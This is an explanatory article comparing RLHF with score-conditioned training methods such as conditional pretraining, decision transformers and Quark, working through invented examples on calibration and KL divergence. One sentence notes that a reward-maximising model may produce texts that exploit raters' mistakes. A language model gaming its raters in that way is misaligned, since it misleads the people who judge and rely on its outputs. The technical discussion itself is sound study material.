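# Training language models and agents on a desired score: does it keep prediction separate from preference?

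## Predicting text and preferring text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually first pretrain it to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents. They then tune it towards answers that people like, often by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to raise the scores. A less common method combines parts of both stages. Developers attach a score to each text, train the model to predict text given its score, and ask for a high score when they use the model. Researchers have applied the same idea to agents that act in games or control robots, under names such as upside-down reinforcement learning and the decision transformer. The method is attractive because training deals only with what the data contain, and whoever sets the score at run time supplies the preference. Whether it keeps prediction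 and preference separate is disputed, and the answer depends on what a model's probabilities mean after each kind of training.

### What a next-token model learns

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text x gives the probability of the whole text:

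P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining runs the model over real documents. At each position, it computes the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token given probability 0.5 and 4.6 for a token given probability 0.01. The losses for a document add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole document, so a model that gets each token's probability right also gets the probability of the whole text right, as *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) explains.

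This loss pulls the model towards the true frequencies, as an invented example shows. Suppose the data contain many texts that answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?", half saying Canberra (which is correct) and half saying Sydney. If we ignore differences in wording, there are only two outcomes. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. A model that gives Canberra 0.7 has a lower loss on the Canberra texts (0.357) but a much higher one on the Sydney texts (1.204), so its average is 0.780. A model that gives Sydney 0.7 has the same average loss. Statisticians call such a scoring rule strictly proper, which *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines to mean that the true distribution is the only forecast with the best expected score.

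The 50/50 split is the base distribution of the example, meaning the distribution in the data before anyone takes a score into account. The lopsided model's extra cost, 0.087, also has a name. It is the KL divergence from the base distribution p to the model's distribution q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are the same, and swapping them generally changes its value. The remaining 0.693 of the log loss comes from variety in the data, which no model can remove, so lowering the log loss means lowering the KL divergence between the data and the model.

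### Calibration, and what the predictions are about

No real model reaches the exact optimum. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that developers search a restricted family of models, which is unlikely to contain the true distribution. A model can still be calibrated, which is a weaker property but usually the one people want from a probability. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses.

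Log loss favours calibration because a simple adjustment can lower a miscalibrated model's loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a short version of the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The adjustment multiplies the probabilities of all texts the model rates above some threshold by a factor s, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. The slope of the loss at s = 1 equals, in size, the gap between the total probability the model gives that group and the group's real share of the data. In the Australian example, the model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 when the true figure is 0.5 has a slope of 0.2, so slightly reducing Canberra's probability lowers the loss. Training that has settled at a minimum should have removed any such slope, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

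This needs only local optimality, meaning that no simple correction to the model's own outputs would lower its loss. The model may still be far from the best possible predictor. Błasiok and colleagues prove that predictors close to optimal in this local sense are close to calibrated, and the reverse. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the equivalence from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. In its example, a model puts 70% on its favoured answer but is right 60% of the time, so shifting some weight off that answer whenever the confidence is 70% would reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues treat the claim that pretraining finds such corrections as an assumption, though a plausible one.

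A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about text, noting that a model that assigns equal probability to every string passes their threshold test without having learned anything about language.

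A language model's probabilities are predictions about text, so they can be poor estimates of what is true. The 50% on Sydney correctly predicts what people write, but it is a bad estimate of the probability that Sydney is Australia's capital. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives another example: language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Even a perfect predictor of text can give probabilities that don't match the events described when the texts record people's choices. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a sensible person guessing the next toss will always write "heads". In a collection of such guesses, the correct prediction for the next word is "heads" with probability 1, and the 60% appears nowhere in the output. Log loss justifies treating the probabilities as predictions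 of the data, but whether they can be taken as anything more depends on how the data was produced.

### What changes when training maximises reward

A reward is a number that measures how good an output or a step is. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode, such as one game. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in a given situation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) treats the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the next-token distribution as the policy. A separate reward model gives the finished text a single score, so the reward and the return are usually the same for text, but they differ for an agent that collects rewards over hundreds of steps.

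Any predictor becomes a policy once somebody samples from it and acts on the result. The word "policy" describes how the probabilities are used. Two models with the same architecture and output format can still differ entirely in what training fitted those probabilities to.

Suppose raters call 90% of the Canberra texts in the example good, and 30% of the Sydney texts, since some raters do not know the capital either. A good rating earns a reward of 1 and any other rating earns 0. A policy that writes "Canberra" with probability q and "Sydney" otherwise then earns 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q on average. This average rises linearly with q, from 0.60 for the base distribution (q = 0.5) to 0.90 at q = 1, so the policy with the highest average reward always writes "Canberra".

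Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe this as the difference between a generative model and a policy. A generative model should capture a varied distribution of texts, while a policy should pick the best action. Pure reward maximisation therefore produces a model that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or splits it among texts that tie for the highest score. They argue that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective has no term for the spread of the distribution. They partly accept the objection that people only want the best output for a translation or a summary, but answer that a model which keeps its full distribution also lets users measure how uncertain it is.

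In practice developers hold the model back. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then tunes the language model to maximise

average reward − β · D(tuned model ‖ original model)

where β sets the price of moving away from the original. In the example, the policy that always writes "Canberra" lies 0.69 from the base distribution, and with a high enough price that is too far. The best compromise multiplies each text's original probability by an exponential function of its reward, so some weight stays on Sydney.

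The penalty prevents collapse, but it does not turn the model's probabilities back into pure predictions. If a tuned model gives Canberra a probability of 0.95, perhaps 95% of the texts say Canberra, or perhaps only half do and raters prefer that answer. Nobody can tell which from the number alone; recovering the prediction would require the original model, the reward and β. Nakkiran and colleagues also see no theoretical reason to expect calibration after RLHF, or after direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They add that their theory does not rule calibration out, so measurements have to settle the matter.

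Experiments have found this loss of predictive skill. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well Llama 2 and OLMo models predicted text from nine collections before and after RLHF. The tuned versions did consistently worse. This is unsurprising on web pages and Wikipedia, but it also happened on conversations with chat assistants, which are close to the material RLHF aims at. Further training on the same collections did not close the gap. When the tuned models continued their own text, they gave the top token a probability of nearly 0.9 on average, compared with well below 0.7 for the original models. Li and colleagues suspect that this narrowing is useful because predicting where its own text is going helps a system write a long, coherent answer. The models are now old, and the experiment does not establish whether the original predictions can still be recovered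 from the tuned weights. Still, the tuned models' output probabilities are hard to read as forecasts of text in general.

### Asking for a good text

The alternative keeps the log loss and changes the data. Someone scores each text and puts a control token in front of it, a special symbol that marks a property of the text, here "good" or "bad". The model then learns the distribution of text given the token through ordinary next-token training on the labelled texts, which is known as conditional training. *CTRL* (2019) describes a language model of this kind, which learns P(x | c) from raw text with a control code c in front. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a reward to choose the token. They put "good" before segments that scored above a threshold and "bad" before the rest, then sampled text after "good" at run time.

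What the model should then output follows from Bayes' rule:

P(x | good) = P(x) · P(good | x) / P(good)

For the Australian example, counting is enough. Out of every 100 texts:

| Answer | Rated good | Rated bad | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Sydney | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

So P(good) is 0.60, and 45 of the 60 good texts name Canberra, which makes P(Canberra | good) = 0.75. The formula gives the same result: 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75. After the "bad" token, the model should give Canberra a probability of 5/40, or 0.125. A person who knows how often each token occurs can undo the conditioning by weighting the two answers by those frequencies. This gives back the base distribution, 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, so no information about the original data is lost.

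The 0.75 is a frequency in a specific set of texts, and anyone with the labelled data can check it. It is not the probability that Canberra is the capital, nor the share of Canberra texts that raters like, which is 0.9. The argument from log loss to calibration also applies here, because the training procedure treats the token like any other piece of context. The argument is most reliable when the data contain many texts with that token in that context.

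Conditioning shifts the base distribution less than reward maximisation does. The conditioned distribution has a KL divergence of 0.13 from the base distribution, compared with 0.69 for the reward-maximising policy, which always answers "Canberra". The conditioned distribution still gives the wrong city a probability of one quarter, because a quarter of the approved texts name it. If the raters judged outputs as they judged the data, they would approve of 60% of the base distribution's outputs, 75% of the conditioned distribution's and 90% of the maximiser's. The 75% approval rate matches the conditioned distribution's probability of "Canberra" only by coincidence.

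Preference still enters the procedure at two points, first when raters decide what counts as good, and again when a user puts the "good" token in front of a text that does not exist yet. The token then expresses what the user wants, but the model continues as though someone had already rated the text "good".

People disagree about whether such a model is still a predictor. Some think it is, and that only the token expresses a preference. Others think conditioning is another form of reinforcement learning, since the token moves probability towards whatever the raters reward. A third view accepts the model's predictions but doubts that they lead to good choices. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that agents derived from a predictive model can act badly even when the model is as good as possible. Two factual questions are relevant to all these views: whether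 users can in practice read the conditioned model's probabilities as predictions, and how much performance the method loses compared with maximising the reward directly.

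## How the four methods are trained and used

### Upside-down reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning agents rely on a value function, which takes a situation and an action and predicts the return that will follow. The agent then picks actions with high predicted returns. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the return an input and the action the output. He calls this input a command. In its basic form, it consists of a desired return and a horizon, the number of steps available for collecting that return. The model outputs a probability for each possible action.

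The commands for training come from the agent's own past. Suppose an agent collected 7 points between its 20th and 50th steps. Its action at step 20 is then an example of how to start collecting 7 points in 30 steps, even if the agent was acting at random. Every pair of steps yields such an example, so a record of 1,000 steps contains about half a million. Training is ordinary supervised learning, in which the model receives the situation and the command and has to predict the recorded action.

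Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. They call the trained model a behaviour function and define its output as a conditional probability:

B(a | s, d, h) = P( action = a | state = s, return over the next h steps = d )

The definition assumes that after action a the agent carries on as it did in the record. With only a few possible situations, B could be computed by counting what share of the recorded h-step stretches that start in s and earn d begin with a. In the paper's toy example, an agent at the start can either take 1 point and finish, or take 2 points and land in a state where the only move loses 1 point. For the command "2 points in one step", B picks the second option. For "1 point in one step" it picks the first, and for "1 point in two steps" it picks the second, because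 2 − 1 = 1. If the first option also earned 2 points, both would satisfy the command for 2 points in one step, and B would split its probability between them according to how often each appears in the record.

Most tasks have far too many situations for counting, so Srivastava and colleagues fit a neural network by minimising

loss = − Σ log B( aₜ | sₜ, dₜ, hₜ )

over stretches drawn from past episodes. This is the log loss of a language model, applied to actions. (Their general definition allows any proper scoring rule, and the model need not be a neural network: *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) lists a random forest as an alternative.) The command appears only as an input. Nothing in the loss depends on how well the model could forecast the return itself.

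At the optimum, the model's output probabilities match the frequencies in the record. Schmidhuber gives the example of a video game with two equally long paths around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. If both appear equally often in the record, the model learns to go left with 50% probability at the fork. Beyond the fork, only one fast way remains, so the model can put nearly all its probability on a single action.

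During an episode, the surrounding program updates the command after every step. It subtracts the latest reward from the desired return and shortens the horizon by one step, so "200 points in 100 steps" becomes "197 points in 99 steps" after a reward of 3. When testing the agent, Srivastava and colleagues also keep the horizon from falling below 1 and cap the desired return at an estimate of the highest achievable return. They use the cap because a negative reward raises the desired return, possibly beyond what is achievable from that point. Among common test problems, they saw this only in a simulation of landing a spacecraft.

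Their agent gathers its data as it learns. It starts with a few random episodes, trains on them, acts on new commands, stores the resulting episodes and trains again. To push this loop towards high returns, the program keeps only a fixed number of the best episodes so far and sets each new desired return slightly above what the top stored episodes achieved. If those top episodes average 200 points with a standard deviation of 20, it draws a desired return between 200 and 220. The desired horizon is the average length of the same episodes.

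Because of this selection, B's probabilities describe frequencies in a memory of the best episodes from an agent that earlier versions of B controlled. The loss is still a plain log loss, but the base distribution shifts towards high returns during training. Srivastava and colleagues note that, as a side effect, the finished agent may not reliably follow commands for low returns, because it was trained on such examples only early on. In their version, preference therefore enters through the choice of training data as well as through the command.

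### The decision transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) removed the loop by using offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy is learned from recorded episodes without new trials. For Atari video games, the data were 500,000 of the 50 million steps that a different agent had played while it was learning. For simulated robots, they were standard collections of episodes from agents of known skill. The paper also replaced the network that processes one situation at a time with a transformer, the architecture of most language models, which processes a whole sequence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this return-conditioned sequence modelling and contrasts it with methods that learn Bellman backups, which estimate a state's value from the estimated value of the next state.

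An episode of T steps becomes the sequence

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T

where s stands for a state, a for an action, and R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T for the return-to-go. Chen and colleagues use returns-to-go in place of the individual rewards because the next action should depend on what the agent still has to earn. Rewards in the sequence would only record what it had already earned. They call the elements tokens, but a return-to-go enters the model as a number, through a learned linear layer, and doesn't come from a fixed vocabulary. A user can therefore enter a value that never occurs in the data. The model sees the last K steps, which makes 3K tokens, with K = 30 for most of the Atari games and 20 for most of the robot tasks.

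Only the actions carry loss. When the actions are discrete, such as the buttons of a game controller, the model minimises

loss = − (1/K) Σ log P( aₜ | R̂₁, s₁, a₁, …, R̂ₜ, sₜ )

with the sum running over the K steps in view. Chen and colleagues report that also predicting the states or the returns-to-go did not improve performance, so the standard version leaves both out. As a result it gives no probability for the return, and a user who enters a target can't find out from the model how likely that target is.

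For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, they use the squared error between the predicted and the recorded action. The best prediction under squared error is an average, so the model outputs a single action rather than a distribution over actions. If half the recorded drivers steered left around an obstacle and half steered right in the same situation, the model would do best by predicting straight ahead. Srivastava and colleagues instead predicted a normal distribution for each continuous action, which gives a spread as well as an average. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) describes a later variant by Zheng and colleagues that also outputs a distribution. It adds an entropy term, which favours varied actions, so that the agent can keep learning from its own trials.

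A short invented example shows how the return-to-go works. In training, suppose a recorded episode has rewards of 2, 0 and 3. Its returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3, and the model learns to predict the recorded action at each step with these numbers in view. At run time there is no finished episode to compute them from, so the user sets the first number, here 10, and the program derives the others by subtraction:

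| Step | Return-to-go in the input | Reward received | Return-to-go carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

At step 1, the model reads the target 10 and the state s₁, and outputs the action a₁. The game returns a reward of 4 and a new state s₂. The reward is subtracted from the target, leaving 6, so at step 2 the model reads 10, s₁, a₁, 6, s₂ and outputs a₂. This action earns no reward, so the target is still 6 at step 3, where the agent earns a reward of 5.

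If the episode ends there, the agent has earned 9 of the 10 requested points, leaving a return-to-go of 1. This never happens in the training data, where every return-to-go is the sum of the rewards that actually followed. At run time, the return-to-go is instead the number of points still requested, which the agent may not earn.

### Conditional pretraining

Language models with labels in front of the text are slightly older than either of these agents. *CTRL* placed its control codes at the start of whole texts. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) reports that CTRL had 1.6 billion parameters and around 50 codes, and that users could add a high or low rating after the code for reviews. Users could already ask for a text with a particular score, but the score was the reviewer's rating of a product and did not measure the quality of the writing.

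Korbak and colleagues made the label a judgement of the text itself, and attached it to much smaller units. They mark each sentence, or each line of code, and report that this worked substantially better than marking whole documents. They ran the procedure on three tasks, each with an automatic scorer in place of human raters:

| Task | Training text | Unit | Scorer | Condition for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
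| Avoiding toxic language | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public text collection | Sentence | Detoxify, a classifier of offensive comments | Probability of toxicity no higher than about 0.00056 |
| Avoiding personal data | Documents from the Pile | Sentence | Scrubadub, a detector of names, addresses, card numbers and the like | No personal data found |
| Following the Python style guide | 1.5 million Python files | Line | pycodestyle, a style checker | No violation found |

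All other units get the "bad" token. For personal data and Python style, the token records whether a given program found anything. For toxicity, it depends on a cut-off, which Korbak and colleagues chose by how well the trained model scored on avoiding toxic text and on general ability. A sentence that any reader would find harmless can still count as "bad" because the classifier gave it a 1% chance of being toxic. After "good", the model therefore predicts the kind of sentences that passed this test.

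The loss is the log loss of the whole labelled document. With xⁱ for the i-th sentence and cⁱ for its control token, it is

loss = − log P( c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ )

and by the chain rule this splits into two sums:

loss = − Σ log P( cⁱ | everything before cⁱ ) − Σ log P( xⁱ | cⁱ and everything before it )

The first sum trains the model to predict a sentence's label from the text before the sentence, and the second trains it to predict the sentence given its label. Because of the first sum, a conditionally pretrained model also learns to forecast scores, unlike the standard decision transformer. In the Australian capital example, it would learn to give "good" a probability of 0.60 after the question. A user can undo the conditioning with this probability and so recover the base distribution without going back to the training data.

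Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences without a control token. They found that this slightly improved the model's general ability and made it only negligibly worse at avoiding unwanted text. They measured general ability by how closely the model's distribution matched that of GPT-3, a much larger model, and they suspect that this measure explains the gain. GPT-3's texts contain no control tokens, so they would differ from the training data of a model trained only on labelled sentences. Leaving out some tokens also gives the model a little direct training in predicting sentences without being given their labels.

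To write a text, the model starts from a marker for the beginning of a document followed by "good". It would normally then produce a new control token after each sentence, because the training documents contain them there. For the toxicity and personal-data tasks, Korbak and colleagues block both tokens by setting their probabilities to zero. This keeps the tokens out of the finished text, but only the first sentence then directly follows a "good", and later ones resemble the unlabelled 1%. For ordinary Python samples they block only "bad". The model can then put "good" in front of each new line, and a program removes the tokens afterwards. If the model predicts with a probability of 0.3 that the next line will break the style guide, blocking "bad" discards that prediction and redistributes the 0.3 among the remaining tokens, mostly to "good". Blocking "bad" is thus a second way to state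 a preference at run time, and it overrides one of the model's predictions.

The sampling settings move the output further from the learned distribution. For their main tests, Korbak and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which exaggerates differences between probabilities, and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" were single tokens with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the temperature alone would raise Canberra's share of the samples to 0.83. Anyone who wants the model's predictions has to read the probabilities before these adjustments, because the frequencies in its finished texts will differ from them.

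The models in these experiments use the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and train on 3.32 billion tokens. This is about the amount of text that published scaling rules recommend for the size, but both figures are tiny by today's standards. Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with standard pretraining and with four other ways of using the same scores:

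- Filtering drops documents whose average score is too low.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in low-scoring segments.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's log-probability by an exponential function of its score.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting the score that the model expected.

Conditional training is the only one of these methods that applies an unweighted log loss to all of the data. Filtering keeps the log loss but changes the training texts, so it changes what the model learns to predict. The other methods change the loss.

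To compare the results, the researchers scored 4,096 samples from each model with the same scorers that had labelled the training data. They estimated the distance from GPT-3 as a KL divergence, using 4,096 texts written by GPT-3 with "good" placed in front of each. They also used another language model to search for prompts that provoke unwanted text, over ten rounds, and ran standard tests of language understanding and programming. To test whether the scores are needed from the start, they took ordinary models after 50% or 90% of the training text and used the scores only for the rest.

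### Quark

People wrote the texts for conditional pretraining, and the labels never change. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, start from a model that has already gone through pretraining and have it write its own training data. The name is short for quantized reward conditioning, spelled with a K. In their toxicity experiment, the starting model is GPT-2 Large, and the material is a set of 85,000 prompts from a benchmark of openings known to draw offensive continuations. Perspective, a Google service for rating comments, scores each continuation from 0 for toxic to 1 for harmless. The algorithm then runs in a loop:

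1. The model writes a continuation for each prompt, and the scorer rates it.
2. The program sorts all the rated texts and divides them into K groups of equal size, called quantiles. Lu and colleagues use K = 5 for toxicity. Each group has its own reward token, from r₁ for the worst fifth to r₅ for the best.
3. The model trains on texts from all five groups, with the group's token attached to the prompt.
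4. The model writes new continuations with r₅ attached. The program scores them, adds them to the pool and returns to step 2.

After the last round, users attach r₅ to their own prompts. Lu and colleagues used the same procedure to steer sentiment, with a sentiment classifier as the scorer and again with five groups. They also used it to reduce repetition.

Sorting keeps only the order of the rewards, not their size. Two continuations with scores of 0.80 and 0.99 get the same token if both are in the best fifth. This makes training less sensitive to how the scores are spread. It also means Quark doesn't need an estimate of the expected reward. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Lu and colleagues compare it with, subtracts such an estimate from each actual reward, which often requires training a second model.

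The boundaries between groups can change each round as new texts join the pool. If each prompt supplies one text per round, the first pool holds 85,000 texts in groups of 17,000, and the second holds 170,000 in groups of 34,000. A text in the best fifth of the first pool can fall into the second-best fifth of the second pool once better texts are added. The token r₅ therefore stands for the best fifth of what the model has written so far. In conditional pretraining, by contrast, the "good" token refers to the same test throughout training.

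For a prompt x and a continuation y from group k, with p₀ for the original model and p for the one in training, the loss is

loss = − log p( y | x, r_k ) + β Σₜ D( p₀( · | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ ) ‖ p( · | x, r_k, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ ) )

Training averages this over the five groups, weighted equally, and over the texts within each group. The first part is the log loss on the continuation. It excludes the reward token, so Quark never learns to predict which group a text belongs to. The second part is a KL penalty, weighted by β, that compares the two models' next-token distributions at every position.

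The KL penalty in RLHF has the two models the other way round, as D(tuned ‖ original), and the order matters here. Written out, D(p₀ ‖ p) equals a constant minus Σ p₀ · log p. Apart from the constant, this is another log loss, with the original model's predictions in the place of data. The whole objective therefore amounts to log loss on a blend, with one part text from group k and β parts original model. For a given context, the best next-token distribution is

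p = ( f + β · p₀ ) / ( 1 + β )

where f stands for the frequencies in the group. Suppose 75% of the texts in the best group answer "Canberra", the original model gives it 50%, and β is 0.25. The trained model should then settle at (0.75 + 0.125) / 1.25 = 0.70. A reader could still interpret 0.70 as a prediction, but of a mixture that exists in no collection of texts. Recovering the group's own frequency takes β and the original model.

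Lu and colleagues present Quark as a reinforcement learning algorithm and also credit the decision transformer and control codes as sources. They list two differences from the decision transformer: Quark collects new samples, and it has a single reward for the whole text, so there is no return-to-go to update.

### Choosing the score to ask for

Training determines what the model predicts for each score, but someone still has to choose which score to request. The simplest rule is to request the highest. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarises upside-down reinforcement learning as predicting the action from the state and the reward, then setting the reward to its maximum at run time. Conditional pretraining and Quark do the equivalent by using "good" or r₅. This rule is fairly safe with tokens, because the training data includes many texts for each token a user can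 choose. Quark's sorting guarantees this for r₅. However, users can't request anything better than the top group.

A numerical target has no such limit. Chen and colleagues set the targets for their decision transformers by hand for each task. In Breakout and Pong they set the target at about the highest return in the data (90 and 20 points), but in Q*bert and Seaquest they set it at about five times the highest (2,500 and 1,450). For most of the robot tasks they chose the level of an expert. For one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, half the expert level worked better because the returns in its data were relatively low. No recorded episode matches a target of five times the maximum, so the argument that log loss leads to calibrated probabilities does not apply there. The data contain no frequencies for the output to match, and the model can only extrapolate.

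Srivastava and colleagues request returns closer to those in the data. When they test an agent, they ask for the average return of its recent best episodes, assuming it can repeat what it has done before. They point out that this assumption fails in some environments where chance affects the outcome.

Schmidhuber also suggests training on commands that ask for "more than" a given return, with an extra input to distinguish them from commands that ask for "exactly" that return. An agent that earned 8 points in 10 steps has also shown how to earn more than 4, 6 or 7, so the same episode can supply several training examples. A "more than" condition covers every episode above the threshold, much as "good" covers every sentence that passes the test. It therefore draws on more data than a condition on one exact return, and it includes unusually good episodes. In *Learning Relative Return Policies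 With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) trained agents on commands that state how the return should compare with a given value. They tested two small problems, choosing between options with different payoffs and balancing a pole on a cart.

A model that also predicts returns can be used to help choose the target. Chen and colleagues tried this in a demonstration outside their main experiments. They trained a decision transformer on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points to find short paths to a goal, and had it predict the return-to-go as well as the action. To pick a target, they multiplied the model's probability for each path length k by (11 − k)¹⁰. This factor is about 58 times as large for a path of 2 steps as for one of 5, but a length with zero probability stays at zero.

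Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, built a full system on this idea. They trained single models on 41 Atari games, using 4.1 billion steps recorded while other agents were learning to play, with no filtering for quality. Setting a target by hand for each game would be laborious, and a good score in one game may be a poor one in another. They therefore moved the return-to-go after the picture on the screen, so that the model can predict it from the picture. The action and the reward follow at each step. The loss covers returns, actions and rewards, all as discrete tokens, but not the pictures.

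The return tokens are whole numbers from −20 to 100. At each step of a game, the model first gives a probability for every possible return R. The program then tilts this distribution upwards:

log P( R | expert ) = log P( R ) + κ · ( R + 20 ) / 120 + constant

with κ = 10 throughout. It draws a target from the tilted distribution, and the model chooses an action given that target. The formula is Bayes' rule with an assumed likelihood: Lee and colleagues simply posit that the probability of expert play grows exponentially with the return. They trained no classifier to recognise experts and asked no human raters.

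With κ = 10, every 12 extra points multiply a return's weight by e, or about 2.72. An invented forecast shows the effect:

| Return R | Model's prediction | Weight relative to R = 0 | Probability after tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.175 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 2.72 | 0.238 |
| 36 | 0.10 | 20.1 | 0.586 |
| 100 | 0.000001 | 4,160 | 0.001 |

The return of 36, to which the model assigns a low but not negligible probability, becomes the most common target. The return of 100 is rarely drawn despite having by far the largest weight, because the model assigns it a probability of only one in a million. Setting the target to 100 by hand would have ignored that forecast. Lee and colleagues also excluded the least likely returns and actions before drawing. As an alternative to the tilt, they drew 128 returns from the model's untilted forecast and used the highest, which they found worked about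 as well.

The program chooses a new target at every step instead of subtracting rewards from an initial request. If the game takes a bad turn, the predicted returns fall and the targets fall with them. This version separates prediction from preference more cleanly than the others, since log loss fits both P(R) and the probabilities of the actions given R, and the preference is one formula outside the model. The formula can change without retraining. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) changes it by replacing the shared exponential curve with one estimated separately for each game, using recorded data on which returns experts achieve. In the game Amidar, for example, the estimated curve looks more like a bell than an exponential.

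### The methods side by side

| Method | Is the score itself predicted? | Data | Penalty besides the prediction loss | Score requested at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upside-down reinforcement learning (Srivastava and colleagues) | No, only actions | Self-generated, keeping the best episodes | None | Average return of the best recent episodes |
| Decision transformer | No, only actions | Fixed | None | A number set by hand, reduced by each reward |
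| Conditional pretraining | Yes, the control tokens carry loss | Fixed | None | "Good", with "bad" or both tokens blocked afterwards |
| Quark | No, only the text | Self-generated, sorted again each round | KL divergence between the original and the trained model | The top reward token |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Yes, returns and rewards carry loss | Fixed | None | A draw from the predicted returns, tilted upwards |

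## The case that the conditioned model is still a predictor

The conditioned model is trained to predict labelled texts. A model that does this as well as possible has learned how text is distributed given its rating, and its training does not reward it for writing text that raters would like better. RLHF, by contrast, trains a model to write text that scores highly, and only the KL penalty preserves variety that does not help the score.

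Supporters of conditioning expect two benefits. The outputs should stay varied, which helps a user who wants to choose from several continuations. The user can also ask for a high score that people regularly reach, whereas a model that maximises the score may produce texts that exploit the raters' mistakes. Both benefits depend on the model learning the conditional distribution, and there is a short proof that log loss favours learning it.

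### Why log loss leads to the conditional distribution

Let P(c) be the share of texts with control token c, and P(x | c) the share of those texts that read x. Write q(x | c) for the model's probability. The average log loss on the texts is

average loss = − Σ_c P(c) Σ_x P(x | c) · log q(x | c)

Adding and subtracting log P(x | c) inside the sum splits it into two parts:

average loss = Σ_c P(c) · H( P(· | c) ) + Σ_c P(c) · D( P(· | c) ‖ q(· | c) )

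H is the entropy, which measures the variety among texts with the same token and doesn't depend on the model. D is the KL divergence from the true conditional distribution to the model's, which is never negative and is zero only when the two match. The average loss is therefore lowest when q(x | c) = P(x | c) for every token that occurs in the data. The proof doesn't depend on what the token means, so it would also hold if the token were the name of a language or the year of publication instead of "good".

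In the Australian example, the entropy is 0.562 after "good" and 0.377 after "bad". Their average, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, is 0.488, which is the lowest possible loss with the token. Without the token, the lowest possible loss is 0.693. The token lowers the loss because it carries information about the answer.

Suppose a model shifts further towards the answers raters prefer and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 after "good". Raters would approve of 87% of its answers instead of 75%, so reinforcement learning would reward the change. But the average log loss after "good" would rise from 0.562 to 0.787, because a quarter of the good texts still name Sydney. Log loss rises in the same way whenever a model gives a preferred outcome more probability than its frequency in the labelled data.

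The conditioned model also trains on fixed data, so the recorded word always comes next, whatever the model predicted. A prediction therefore cannot make later words easier to predict or raise the text's score. Under RLHF, each word the model chooses becomes part of the context for the next, so a choice can raise the score through its effect on much later words. Some supporters conclude that a conditioned model is less likely to acquire goals that conflict with the user's, because its training does not reward favouring one outcome over another. The people whose writing it predicts may still have goals of every kind.

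Critics doubt that the distinction is so fundamental. Both procedures produce a network that turns a context into a list of probabilities, and either list can be sampled in the same way. They add that imitating capable people may produce an agent just as readily as reinforcement learning does. Supporters reply that the lists have different meanings. A strictly proper scoring rule fits the conditioned model's numbers to frequencies, so it makes sense to treat them as probabilities of something in the data. This reply is sound for the numbers, but the claim about goals is more speculative because the proof covers only the model's outputs at the optimum, not how the network computes them.

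The proof also has conditions. The data must not depend on what the model writes. If it does, the model still fits the conditional distribution of its current data, but that distribution changes during training. The loss must have no added penalty, since that would shift the optimum. The network must be flexible enough to give each token its own distribution, and training must come close to the minimum without memorising the examples. Learning a distribution for every score is harder than learning only to write good text, which can reduce performance.

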